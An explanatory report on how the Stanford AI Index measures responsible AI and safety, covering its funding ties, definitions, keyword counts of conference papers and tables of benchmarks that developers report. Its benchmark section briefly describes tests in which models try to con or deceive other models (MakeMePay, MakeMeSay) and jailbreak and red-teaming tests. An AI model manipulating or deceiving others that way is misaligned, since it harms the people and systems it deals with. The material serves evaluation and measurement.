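# How the Stanford AI Index Report measures responsible AI and safety

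## What the AI Index is and how it defines responsible AI

The AI Index is an annual statistical report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Its editors gather data on research, model performance, investment, jobs, education, law and public opinion, much of it from other organisations, and publish it as several hundred pages of charts and commentary. There have been nine editions since 2017, with none in 2020. Each is named after the year it was published but mostly covers the year before, so the 2026 edition is mainly about 2025.

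One chapter of the AI Index covers responsible AI (RAI), an umbrella term for safety, security, fairness, privacy, transparency and related properties of AI systems. The chapter measures safety through counts of papers and incidents, test scores, survey answers, and a table of which developers publish results on which tests. Each edition since 2024 has reached much the same conclusion about developers' testing, that the leading companies report results on the same tests of ability but rarely on shared tests of safety. Stanford HAI (2025) counted 467,851 website views and 114,497 downloads of the 2025 edition by September of that year.

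### Origins, governance and money

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that began in December 2014. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research designed the project to convene a panel of experts about every five years, for at least a century, to reassess the state of AI and its effects on people. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes the Index as a complement to those panels, with an annual report on the volume of activity in AI, technological progress and societal impact. That description does not list safety as a separate topic. The first report is dated December 2017. The founding steering committee had seven members, six of whom were still on it in 2026.

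The web page for Stanford HAI's *AI Index* gives the project's mission as providing "unbiased, rigorously vetted, and globally sourced data" to policymakers, researchers, journalists, executives and the general public. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* says in its introduction that the Index "remains independent", and that this matters because organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the field's data. The Index is an initiative within HAI, which relies on philanthropic support, and its independence does not rule out ties to AI companies.

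The 2026 steering committee has eighteen members, including its two chairs, Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. Five members are listed with company affiliations: Jack Clark (Anthropic, which Clark co-founded), James Manyika (Google), Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce), Yoav Shoham (AI21 Labs) and Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase). All of these companies except JPMorgan Chase develop AI models for sale. The same five people, with the same affiliations, sat on the eleven-member committee for Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), when Clark was one of two co-directors. The share of members from companies has fallen since then only because the committee grew. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), Shoham is the only one of eleven members with a post at an AI developer.

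Companies also help to pay for the Index. The report shows its sponsors as logos. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an outside summary, identifies them as Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the data firm Quid and the IT company Infosys, a new sponsor in 2026. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Index* records a grant of $78,000 in September 2021, under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI. The data providers for 2026 were Quid, the research group Epoch AI, the consultancy McKinsey & Company, GitHub, LinkedIn, Lightcast and Zeki. The writers used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to refine and copy-edit their drafts.

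These industry ties are easy to overstate. The 2024 AI Index criticised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by name for testing their models against different responsible AI benchmarks, and listed this among its ten main takeaways, even though Clark was co-director and Manyika was on the committee. Still, people can shape a statistical report by choosing what to count, without changing any figures, and those who oversee this one include a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models appear in its tables.

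The tie to McKinsey may matter more for the responsible AI chapter than the make-up of the committee. The 2026 front matter lists eighteen contributors to that chapter, at least five of whom work for McKinsey. None of the five committee members with company posts is on the list, though Clark was in 2024.

### From ethics to responsible AI

The Index's coverage of safety grew out of its coverage of ethics. The 2021 edition had a chapter called "Ethical Challenges of AI Applications", which described the lack of data on the subject as surprising and counted what was available. It reported 117 documents setting out principles for AI, published by governments, companies and other bodies between 2015 and 2020, along with 3,047 news articles on AI ethics from 2020 and a growing number of conference papers with ethics words in their titles. A survey about ethics teaching went to 73 universities,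 and 18 replied. The chapter did not measure how AI systems behave, though it referred to a US government study of bias in facial recognition, which the report covered elsewhere.

A more technical chapter replaced the earlier one in 2022, written by Helen Ngo, then a research engineer at the AI developer Cohere, and Ellie Sakhaee, then a programme manager at Microsoft (Stanford HAI, 2022). *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo and Sakhaee, 2022) collected scores on tests of bias, toxic language and truthfulness. One of its headline results compared models by size, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A 2021 model with 280 billion parameters showed a 29% increase in the toxic text that testers could draw out of it, compared with a 2018 model with 117 million. Ngo (2023) wrote the next year's chapter alone, keeping the title and adding a yearly count of AI incidents.

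The chapter has been called *Responsible AI* since 2024, when Anka Reuel of Stanford took it over. Reuel (2024) also widened its scope by adding a global survey of companies and a first comparison of the safety tests that different developers report. Reuel wrote the 2025 chapter too, but the 2026 chapter has no single named author.

The later of those two chapters, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025), described the previous year's Index as "among the first publications" to point out that the field had no standard benchmarks for how safe and responsible a model is. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so that people can compare different models. But the 2021 edition of the Index, published three years earlier than the one Reuel described, had already listed "AI ethics lacks benchmarks and consensus" as one of its nine main takeaways.

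The two complaints differ slightly. In 2021 the editors meant that the field had hardly any benchmarks for connecting the public debate about AI ethics to the technology itself. That shortage was over by 2024, and Ngo had already described a "robust stream" of new ethics benchmarks and other metrics in 2022 alone. Reuel's point in 2024 was that each leading developer picked different benchmarks, so outsiders couldn't compare the models. The claim to have been early may hold for this narrower observation about large language models, but it does not hold for missing benchmarks in general, because the editors had already made that complaint in 2021.

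### What the definitions cover

Reuel's chapters divide responsible AI into four broad dimensions: privacy and data governance, transparency and explainability, fairness, and "security and safety" as a single item. The definition of security and safety covers protecting systems against threats, limiting harm from misuse, and dealing with "inherent safety risks". The 2024 chapter gave two examples of inherent risks: reliability and "the potential dangers of advanced AI systems". The 2025 chapter replaced the words about advanced systems with the monitoring and management of "safety-critical" systems, an engineering term for equipment, such as brakes or flight controls, whose failure can injure people.

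This small change in wording moves the source of danger from what a system can do to where it is deployed. The chapter highlights shifted in the same direction. In 2024 they included a paragraph on extreme risks, which Reuel called difficult to analyse because the threats are theoretical, while the harms of present systems are tangible. The 2025 highlights don't mention extreme risks.

The editors rebuilt the scheme for 2026. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) groups fourteen dimensions into three layers. It gives each dimension a definition, an example and references to outside frameworks, such as the EU's ethics guidelines and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

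| Layer | Dimensions |
| --- | --- |
| Core function and behaviours | Validity and reliability; privacy; data stewardship; fairness and bias; transparency and auditability; explainability; autonomy and human agency; environmental sustainability; factuality and truthfulness |
| System integrity and risk controls | Security; safety; robustness |
| Governance, accountability and enforcement | Accountability and liability; human oversight and contestability |

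Security now means protection against cyber threats and misuse. Robustness means that a system keeps working when its inputs change, a component fails or somebody attacks it. The definition of safety, the longest of the three, begins with an instruction to "specify normal behaviors and affected systems and analyze out-of-bounds conditions". In other words, the people responsible should write down what the system is supposed to do and what it affects, and work out what could happen outside those limits. They should then detect, manage and repair any problems. The AI Index's example is an industrial control system that monitors for anomalies and switches to manual control when they pass a threshold.

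The definition covers harm to people's physical and mental well-being, the environment, political systems and human rights, and its list ends in "etc." It is much less specific about how an AI system might cause that harm. It doesn't mention models that deceive the people testing them, people losing control over a highly capable system, or harm on a catastrophic scale. Helping someone build a weapon would presumably count as misuse, and therefore fall under security. Human oversight, which belongs to the governance layer, concerns a person's chance to challenge or override a decision, and the example given is a job applicant rejected by a screening tool.

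The phrase "out-of-bounds conditions" could be stretched to cover deception and loss of control, but nothing in the wording would lead someone compiling statistics to look for them. The definition also doesn't set a level at which a system counts as safe. It describes a process, and a statistician can measure little about a process beyond whether somebody followed it.

The new scheme has had a limited effect on the evidence. The AI Index defines security and safety separately but reports the data for both under one heading, "Security and Safety", which covers government safety institutes, safety test scores and the results of deliberate attacks on models. It acknowledges that there is little data for mapping AI systems onto the fourteen dimensions, and that the standardised data needed to show progress over time does not exist for fairness, privacy and explainability. Because "responsible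 AI" is such a broad category, any total for it can rise because of work on explainability or bias while work on safety in the narrower sense does not increase.

### Four things a number can measure

The Index separates capability benchmarks, which test what a model can do in subjects such as mathematics and coding, from responsible AI benchmarks such as BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. BBQ gives a model a short scene involving people from different social groups and a question about them. One possible answer fits a stereotype, one goes against it, and one is "Unknown", which is correct when the scene does not contain enough information to decide. A model that keeps choosing the stereotypical answer in those cases shows bias.

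Developers usually publish results of this kind in a system card, also called a model card, which comes with a new model and describes its tests and risks. An AI incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or, in some databases, nearly did. The Index's description of its main source for incidents, the AI Incident Database, has changed. Reuel called it a record of "ethical misuse", while the 2026 report calls it a record of cases where systems caused or nearly caused harm. The newer wording fits better, since one of Reuel's own examples was a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, which can happen without anyone misusing the car.

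Safety progress means a lower risk that AI systems cause harm, or a better ability to prevent that harm. The Index's charts measure research activity, disclosure, test performance or harm, and none measures safety progress directly. A measurement of one of those four things is weak evidence about the other three.

Research activity is the effort people put in, such as the 117 statements of principle in the 2021 edition. These show that many organisations wanted to be on record about AI ethics. Critics cited in that edition replied that such documents are vague and mostly non-binding, so their number could have doubled without any AI system changing.

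Disclosure is what developers choose to publish. If a company has run BBQ privately for two years and then publishes the score in a system card, disclosure increases and outsiders can now check and compare the score, but the model's bias hasn't changed. Disclosure can also decrease while testing continues, as when a company drops a test from its system card but keeps running it.

Test performance, the score itself, is a closer measure of how the system behaves. But Ngo and Sakhaee cautioned that developers can game some leaderboards, that some test sets contain wrong labels, and that a benchmark from 2017 may not suit the conditions in which people used AI in 2022. They also distinguished benchmarks from what they call diagnostic metrics, which measure how a particular system treats a particular group when it is used for a task such as sorting applications. Those metrics are better evidence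 of real effects, but companies have less reason to publish them because doing so doesn't improve their place in any public ranking. Ngo added that bias inside a language model and bias in its practical results may not correlate.

The Index uses incident counts to try to measure harm, meaning what actually happens to people. The counts include only events that somebody noticed and recorded, and Ngo warned that older years may look better than they were because tracking has improved since. Even a perfect count would combine the danger of each use with the amount of use. If people use AI systems twice as much as last year, and each use is a third less likely to hurt someone, the total harm still rises by a third (2 × 2/3 = 4/3). Whether that year counts as safety progress depends on whether safety means the risk per use or the total harm.

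## Counting responsible AI papers at six conferences

The AI Index measures research activity by counting papers accepted at annual conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 1,521 responsible AI papers accepted at six conferences in 2025, up 19% from 1,278 in 2024 and more than four times the 329 in 2019.

Four of the six conferences (AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) are large and cover AI or machine learning in general. The other two, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), are small and deal with AI's effects on people. The editors chose these six to track trends consistently. They accept that the conferences don't represent all responsible AI research, and the count leaves out safety work that companies and institutes publish elsewhere.

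### How the editors find the papers

According to Stanford HAI's 2026 appendix, the editors use a program to copy the listings from the conferences' websites or paper repositories, and pick out papers that contain certain keywords. The appendix prints 62 of these keywords in four lists, for fairness and bias, privacy and data governance, security, and transparency and explainability. People then check the papers that matched the most ambiguous keywords. The editors give the title and abstract of each remaining paper to a large language model, which labels whether the paper belongs under responsible AI. One paper can belong to several categories.

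The editors leave out some details that would affect the count. They don't say whether a keyword has to appear in the title, the abstract or anywhere in the paper, and far more papers contain a word like "safety" somewhere than have it in their titles. They don't name the language model or give its error rate. Their example of an ambiguous keyword is "bias", but the printed lists contain that word only in phrases such as "bias detection". They introduce the lists with the word "include", so the real search may use more terms.

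Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) used the same six conferences and 62 keywords as the latest edition, but people verified all the papers. In the latest edition, a language model did most of that checking. The figures for 2019 to 2024 are identical in both editions, in total and for every subtopic, so the editors seem to have applied the new procedure only to papers from 2025.

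If so, the 19% rise compares papers checked by people with papers checked mostly by a model. The rise would be overstated if the model counts more papers as responsible AI than people would, and understated if it counts fewer. The editors could check this fairly easily by running the model on the 2024 papers and comparing its labels with the ones people gave.

An earlier change affected only the wording. Stanford HAI called these papers "submissions" in the 2024 edition, which would include rejected papers, but called them "accepted" in the 2025 edition and gave the same privacy figures for 2019 to 2023. The percentages published with the counts also fit accepted papers.

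### Which topic grew fastest

The yearly figures come from the charts in the 2025 and 2026 editions.

| Year | All responsible AI papers | Security and safety | Fairness and bias | Transparency and explainability | Privacy and data governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 329 | 162 | 57 | 89 | 39 |
| 2020 | 489 | 168 | 98 | 134 | 124 |
| 2021 | 644 | 215 | 150 | 189 | 150 |
| 2022 | 696 | 285 | 169 | 231 | 92 |
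| 2023 | 992 | 276 | 212 | 393 | 213 |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 521 | 408 | 355 | 186 |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 641 | 462 | 405 | 248 |

The four subtopics for 2025 add up to 1,756, which is 235 more than the total, because a paper with more than one label is counted under each. For example, a paper about checking hiring software for unfair treatment could match the transparency list with the word "audit", the security list with "audits" and the fairness list with "discrimination". It would add one to the total and one to each of those three subtopics.

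Between 79 and 235 papers must have had more than one label in 2025. The number would be 79 if every such paper had all four labels, and 235 if each had just two. The overlap grew from 5% of the total in 2019 to 15% in 2025, so adding up the subtopics slightly overstates the growth.

Stanford HAI calls security and safety "the largest and fastest growing area" of responsible AI research. It is the largest. Whether it grew fastest depends on the period and on how you measure growth:

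- From 2024 to 2025 it grew by 23%, while privacy and data governance grew by 33%.
- It gained the most papers in that year, 120 against 62 for privacy.
- From 2023 to 2025 it grew by 132%, the most of the four, with fairness close behind at 118%.
- From 2019 to 2025 it grew the least in proportion. It roughly quadrupled, while fairness papers increased eightfold.

The editors also correctly write that security and safety has grown the most in absolute terms since 2019. But "fastest growing" normally refers to a rate, and privacy grew faster by the one-year rates they print in the same paragraph. Security and safety accounted for 49% of all responsible AI papers in 2019, the first year of the series, compared with 28% in 2023 and 42% in 2025.

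I would not put much weight on any one-year rate for a subtopic, though.

The number of privacy papers fell from 150 in 2021 to 92 in 2022, rose to 213 in 2023 and fell to 186 in 2024. Most of this change came from NeurIPS, where the count went from 105 to 48 to 160 to 71, even though the conference accepted more papers each year. Researchers' interests rarely shift that much that quickly, so some of the swings probably come from how the editors found the papers.

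### Growth against the size of the conferences

All six conferences have been growing, so the number of responsible AI papers can rise even if their share of all accepted papers does not. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) collected the papers accepted at ten conferences, including these six, and published yearly totals. The six accepted 11,738 papers in 2024 and 15,945 in 2025, an increase of 36%. The number of responsible AI papers grew by 19%, so their share fell from 10.9% to 9.5%.

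The number of security and safety papers rose by 23%, but their share of accepted papers fell from 4.4% to 4.0%. Privacy papers grew by 33%, which kept their share at about 1.6%. Responsible AI's overall share shows little trend over a longer period. It was 9.0% in 2020, peaked at 11.6% in 2023 and then declined. These shares combine data from the AI Index and Silva, and the two sources are consistent. Multiplying the AI Index's percentage for each conference by Silva's total gives about 1,480 responsible AI papers for 2025, close to the published 1,521.

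The editors report that responsible AI made up about 8% of accepted papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025, a share they describe as flat since 2019 except for a fall at AAAI. But the 2025 edition shows larger changes between 2023 and 2024, when the share fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML.

AAAI accounts for most of the latest fall in the overall share. Its percentages imply about 336 responsible AI papers in 2024 and 255 in 2025, while the conference grew by a quarter. The share across the other five conferences fell only from 10.2% to 9.9%. The drop at AAAI could be real or could come from the switch to a language model for checking, which happened in the same year.

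### What the keywords find and miss

The "security and safety" figures are based on a keyword list headed "Security". Its 15 terms include "attacks", "cybersecurity", "fraud detection", "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) and "safety". The list doesn't include "alignment" (the usual name for work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), "deception" or "oversight".

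The choice of keywords can affect which safety papers are counted. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace much of the technical field to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift. None of these names contains a printed AI Index keyword. A paper on scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people can't easily check, would be counted only if it also used a word from the lists.

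Most such authors probably do write "safety" somewhere, which is why it matters where the editors look. Several papers in the AI Index's own bibliography make useful test cases, judged by their titles alone:

| Paper | Match in the title |
| --- | --- |
| Mazeika and colleagues, *HarmBench: A Standardized Evaluation Framework for Automated Red Teaming and Robust Refusal* | "red teaming", on the security list |
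| Souly and colleagues, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* | None |
| Ruan and colleagues, *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* | None |
| Li and colleagues, *The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use with Unlearning* | None exactly; the nearest is "machine unlearning", on the privacy list |

All four papers are about safety. Souly and colleagues test jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Ruan and colleagues look for dangerous mistakes by AI agents. Li and colleagues use unlearning to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Unlearning can also delete personal data, and the editors file the technique under privacy. Searching abstracts would find more of these papers than searching titles.

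The lists also count some safety research under other categories. "Interpretability", the study of what happens inside a model, is on the transparency list. A paper that looks inside a model for signs of deception would therefore count toward transparency. It would count toward security and safety only if it also contained a word from that list.

Other keywords match papers with little connection to safe AI. A paper on detecting stolen bank cards could count towards security and safety because it matches "fraud detection". "Causality", on the transparency list, would match a paper that estimates a drug's effect from patient records. "Discrimination" can mean unfair treatment, but in statistics it also means telling two classes apart. The second check is meant to remove such papers, but nobody outside the project can tell how many remain.

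FAccT and AIES provide a rough test of how many relevant papers the search misses. Nearly every paper at these two conferences should count as responsible AI in the Index's broad sense, but the editors' method classed only 67% of FAccT papers and 55% of AIES papers that way in 2025. Part of the gap comes from subjects such as accountability and environmental impact, which are in the Index's definition of responsible AI but have no keyword list. The method seems to miss at least a third of the relevant work at the conferences where it should be easiest to find. The miss rate at the general conferences could be higher or lower.

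### Two other counts of safety papers

Silva used a different method to classify 69,290 papers from the ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into exactly one class: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Safety meant work to align, interpret or secure very capable AI systems so that they do not pursue unintended goals, be misused, escape human control, or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction or cause another catastrophe. Work on the robustness of narrower systems went into the reliability class.

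By this definition, safety grew from a niche topic with about 35 accepted papers (0.5%) in 2020 to a substantial field with about 1,290 (6.4%) in 2025. The AI Index's security and safety count grew from 168 to 641 over the same years, only slightly faster than the six conferences themselves, so its share of their papers rose only from 3.1% to 4.0%.

The choice of conferences explains some of this difference, because Silva included three on language processing, but the definitions probably explain more. The AI Index classes tricking an image classifier with altered pictures as an "adversarial attack", while Silva's scheme would usually treat it as reliability. Alignment is central to Silva's definition but isn't among the AI Index's keywords. The AI Index therefore starts from a higher count, made up of older security research, and may miss part of the recent growth. Silva calls the definitions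 the "main design decision" of the analysis.

Roytburg and Miller combined the two approaches. After reading surveys of both fields, they wrote 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics. They applied these to 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then had a language model filter the matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. The data omit the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, so they are little use for judging that year.

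For 2020 to 2025, the AI Index counted 2,106 security and safety papers, Silva counted 2,182 safety papers, and Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874. The first two totals are close, but about 59% of Silva's safety papers date from 2025, compared with 30% of the AI Index's.

A broader definition of safety can change the results again. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, found that research had grown since 2016 and that a significant portion of the papers were on safe reinforcement learning. Researchers in that field train a system by trial and error while keeping it within set limits, such as a rule that a robot arm must not hit anyone. This is safety research in the ordinary engineering sense. The AI Index's keyword "safety" would catch much of it, but Silva's definition would exclude most of it unless the system was highly capable.

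### From papers to progress

The paper count is decent evidence that more people are publishing on responsible AI, but much weaker evidence that they are solving its problems, because every accepted paper raises the count by one, whatever it finds. Suppose one team publishes a defence against jailbreaks and another publishes an attack that defeats it. The count goes up by two, but users are no better protected than before. The second paper may still be valuable, since a developer who knows that a defence fails can stop relying on it, but the count doesn't measure that value.

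The number of papers can even rise because the problem is getting worse. If new models are easier to attack, researchers will find more attacks to write about. The keyword list can't distinguish this from a year with many papers on better defences, because both kinds of paper would contain the word "attacks".

Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, and that 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. These figures suggest that few safety papers consider what their results mean for the people AI systems might hurt. Automated tests can be the right tool for a technical question, though, and a paper on securing models may protect people without discussing them.

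The AI Index's total combines papers from two research communities, safety and ethics, that mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of the collaborations in their network of authors were within one community or the other. A rise in the total may therefore come from either one. The subtopic figures, as shares of all accepted papers, are more informative than the total, as long as the method stays the same from year to year.

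### The reversal between the United States and China

The biggest change in the 2026 figures is which countries the papers come from. According to Stanford HAI, the number of responsible AI papers from the United States halved from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while the number from China rose from 322 to 812. The editors call the reversal sharp but consistent with China's overall lead in AI publications and citations.

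Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, a paper from the AI Index team, that China already published the most AI journal and conference papers in 2023, when the United States still led on responsible AI. China's lead in total papers therefore can't by itself explain why the order changed two years later.

The country figures for 2024 have also changed since the editors first published them. The 2025 edition listed 669 papers from the United States and 268 from China. The next year's edition raised those counts by 18% and 20%, although the total for 2024 was still 1,278. The editors don't explain the revision, but they must have changed how they assign papers to countries or filled in missing information about authors.

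| | 2024, as printed in 2025 | 2024, as printed in 2026 | 2025, as printed in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |
| All papers | 1,278 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

The appendix gives no rule for assigning papers to countries. The ten leading countries and territories have 1,811 papers between them for 2025, more than the total of 1,521, so a joint paper evidently counts for more than one. The editors could be using every author's address or only some, and they could assign a paper from an American company's laboratory in Beijing to China, the United States, or both.

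The new language-model check is unlikely to have caused the reversal on its own. It filters for papers about responsible AI, so it could have halved the American figure only if it excluded American papers far more often than Chinese ones. A change in the rule for counting papers by country could more easily have caused the reversal, but only if the editors treated 2024 and 2025 differently.

Some of the shift may well be real. Between the two editions' latest years, Singapore went from 39 papers to 112 and Hong Kong from 46 to 98, increases much larger than the revisions for the United States and China. The American fall is harder to believe. The 2025 edition credited the United States with 3,158 papers over six years, an average of 526 a year. A figure of 394 would be a quarter below that average, in the year when the six conferences accepted the most papers. Until the editors publish the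 rule or somebody recounts the papers by author, the reversal is poor evidence about which country is doing more to make AI safe.

These counts also feed into the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which the AI Index team runs to rank countries by their AI activity. Fattorini and colleagues scored 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars. The six indicators in the responsible AI pillar were a country's number of responsible AI papers at each of the six conferences. On each of these indicators, the country with the most papers got 100 points and the one with the fewest got 0.

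The team wrote that the paper counts were not meant to fully represent a country's responsible AI activity, and that they had included the pillar partly to encourage others to develop better measures. They gave the pillar a low weight, 5.71% of the overall score. The next release, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), extended the data through 2024 and cut the number of indicators, from 42 to 23 according to AI Spectrum India. Al Majalla's *The global AI race heats up* still lists responsible AI among the pillars.

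Under the 2024 weights, the reversal would not have changed the top of the ranking. If the six counts were a single indicator, the United States would lose about 3 points and China would gain about 3, but the gap between them in the 2023 ranking was 30 points. Scores were much closer lower down, where the United Arab Emirates came fifth with 22.72 points and France sixth with 22.54. By the same simplified arithmetic, with the leading country at 788 papers, about 25 more responsible AI papers would have put France ahead.

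## The table of which safety benchmarks developers report

The AI Index uses a reporting table to measure what AI companies disclose about their own models. The table has models across the top and benchmarks down the side, with a mark wherever the developer published a result. Each edition since 2024 has had one table for capability benchmarks and one for responsible AI (RAI) benchmarks. The capability table is always fuller, and that contrast is the AI Index's best-known finding about safety.

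In the 2026 edition, developers had published 36 of a possible 63 results on capability benchmarks but only 5 of 63 on responsible AI benchmarks, down from 17 of 63 the year before. The gap between capability and responsible AI reporting is large in every edition and probably real. The fall from 17 to 5 is harder to interpret, because nearly all of it comes from one company, OpenAI, and the editors did not update their list of safety tests.

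### How the editors make the table

The editors choose models and benchmarks, then mark each result that the developers published. Reuel gave the only full account of the rules, in the appendix to the 2024 chapter. The team took one flagship model from each of five leading developers and read the official paper released with it. They ignored anything the developer or an outsider published later. They also left out academic and professional exams, tests that use anything other than text, and the developers' internal metrics.

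These rules cover how the team filled in the cells, but not why it chose those models and benchmarks. It may have chosen the benchmarks for their popularity among academics. The five RAI benchmarks in the 2024 table are the same five whose popularity Reuel charted two pages earlier, from TruthfulQA, which 369 papers mentioned in 2023, down to BBQ, which 75 mentioned.

The later appendices don't explain the reporting table. Reuel described the survey of companies and the search for conference papers in the 2025 appendix, and Stanford HAI explained only the conference papers in the 2026 appendix.

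Some of the 2024 rules must have changed by 2025. The 2025 table has two OpenAI models, so the editors no longer chose only one per developer. Its capability list includes MMMU, which uses images, and AIME, a mathematics exam for American high-school students. The old rules would have excluded MMMU and arguably AIME. Readers of the two latest editions can't tell whether the editors still looked only at release-day documents, or whether a result on part of a benchmark earns a mark.

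### The 2024 table

The nine capability benchmarks in 2024 were MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC Challenge, WinoGrande, HumanEval, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard, Natural Questions and BoolQ. They cover general knowledge, common sense, coding and school mathematics. The five responsible AI benchmarks were TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods; RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, which test whether it produces toxic text; and BOLD and BBQ, which test whether it is biased.

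| Model | Capability marks (of 9) | RAI marks (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 9 | 3 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini (Google) | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 35 of 45 (78%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

Three developers published a TruthfulQA score, and no more than two published a score for any other RAI benchmark. A year later, Reuel wrote that TruthfulQA had failed to gain wide adoption, and the editors replaced every RAI benchmark on the list except BBQ and every capability benchmark except MMLU.

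### The nine tests in use since 2025

The 2025 and 2026 editions use the same nine responsible AI benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes six of them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, quotes the creators of HarmBench, WMDP and BBQ about the purpose of their benchmarks.

| Test | What happens in it | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ | The model answers questions about people from different social groups, where one answer fits a stereotype | Social bias |
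| HarmBench | Testers try to draw out 510 harmful behaviours that break laws or norms | Refusal under attack |
| Cybench | The model tries to solve hacking puzzles from security competitions | Hacking ability |
| SimpleQA | The model answers short factual questions | Factual accuracy |
| Toxic WildChat | The model responds to the most toxic exchanges in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations | Avoiding unsafe answers |
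| StrongREJECT | Testers wrap harmful requests in known jailbreaks | Resistance to jailbreaks |
| WMDP | The model answers 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security | Hazardous knowledge |
| MakeMePay | The model plays a con artist and tries to talk another model into handing over some of its $100 | Manipulation |
| MakeMeSay | The model tries to get another model to say a secret codeword without raising suspicion | Deception |

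Four of the nine (Cybench, WMDP, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay) measure dangerous knowledge or ability, so a high score means the model could do more harm if misused. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lists Cybench under cyber evaluations, next to tests of attacking websites and networks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better on Cybench than the model before it, and *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* says this makes sense given its improved coding, which is the usual kind of explanation for a rise on a capability benchmark.

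Developers have good reason to run these tests, since they need to know how dangerous a model's skills are before deciding how heavily to guard it. Publishing the results is also useful, but a Cybench score gives some information about what a model can do without showing whether it would refuse to do it. The AI Index's two tables are therefore less distinct than their titles suggest.

### The 2025 and 2026 tables

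The six rows in the 2025 capability list were MMLU or one of two variants, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500, AIME 2024, SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) and MMMU.

| Model, 2025 edition | Capability marks (of 6) | RAI marks (of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 5 | 1 |
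| Grok-2 (xAI) | 4 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 34 of 42 (81%) | 17 of 63 (27%) |

OpenAI's two models had 12 of a possible 18 RAI marks, or two thirds. The other five models had 5 of a possible 45, or 11%. The table supports Reuel's conclusion that developers share capability benchmarks but not RAI ones. It also shows that OpenAI published results on far more of the listed tests than any other developer, which the text doesn't mention.

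For 2026, the editors dropped MATH-500, replaced AIME 2024 with AIME 2025, and added four newer capability benchmarks: ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles), FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), τ²-bench (customer-service tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions in many fields).

| Model, 2026 edition | Capability marks (of 9) | RAI marks (of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
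| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral AI) | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

The capability share also fell, from 81% to 57%. Grok 4.1 has no marks in either table, so its empty RAI column isn't evidence that xAI neglects safety results in particular. Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are much clearer cases of the pattern, with eight and six capability marks respectively and no RAI marks.

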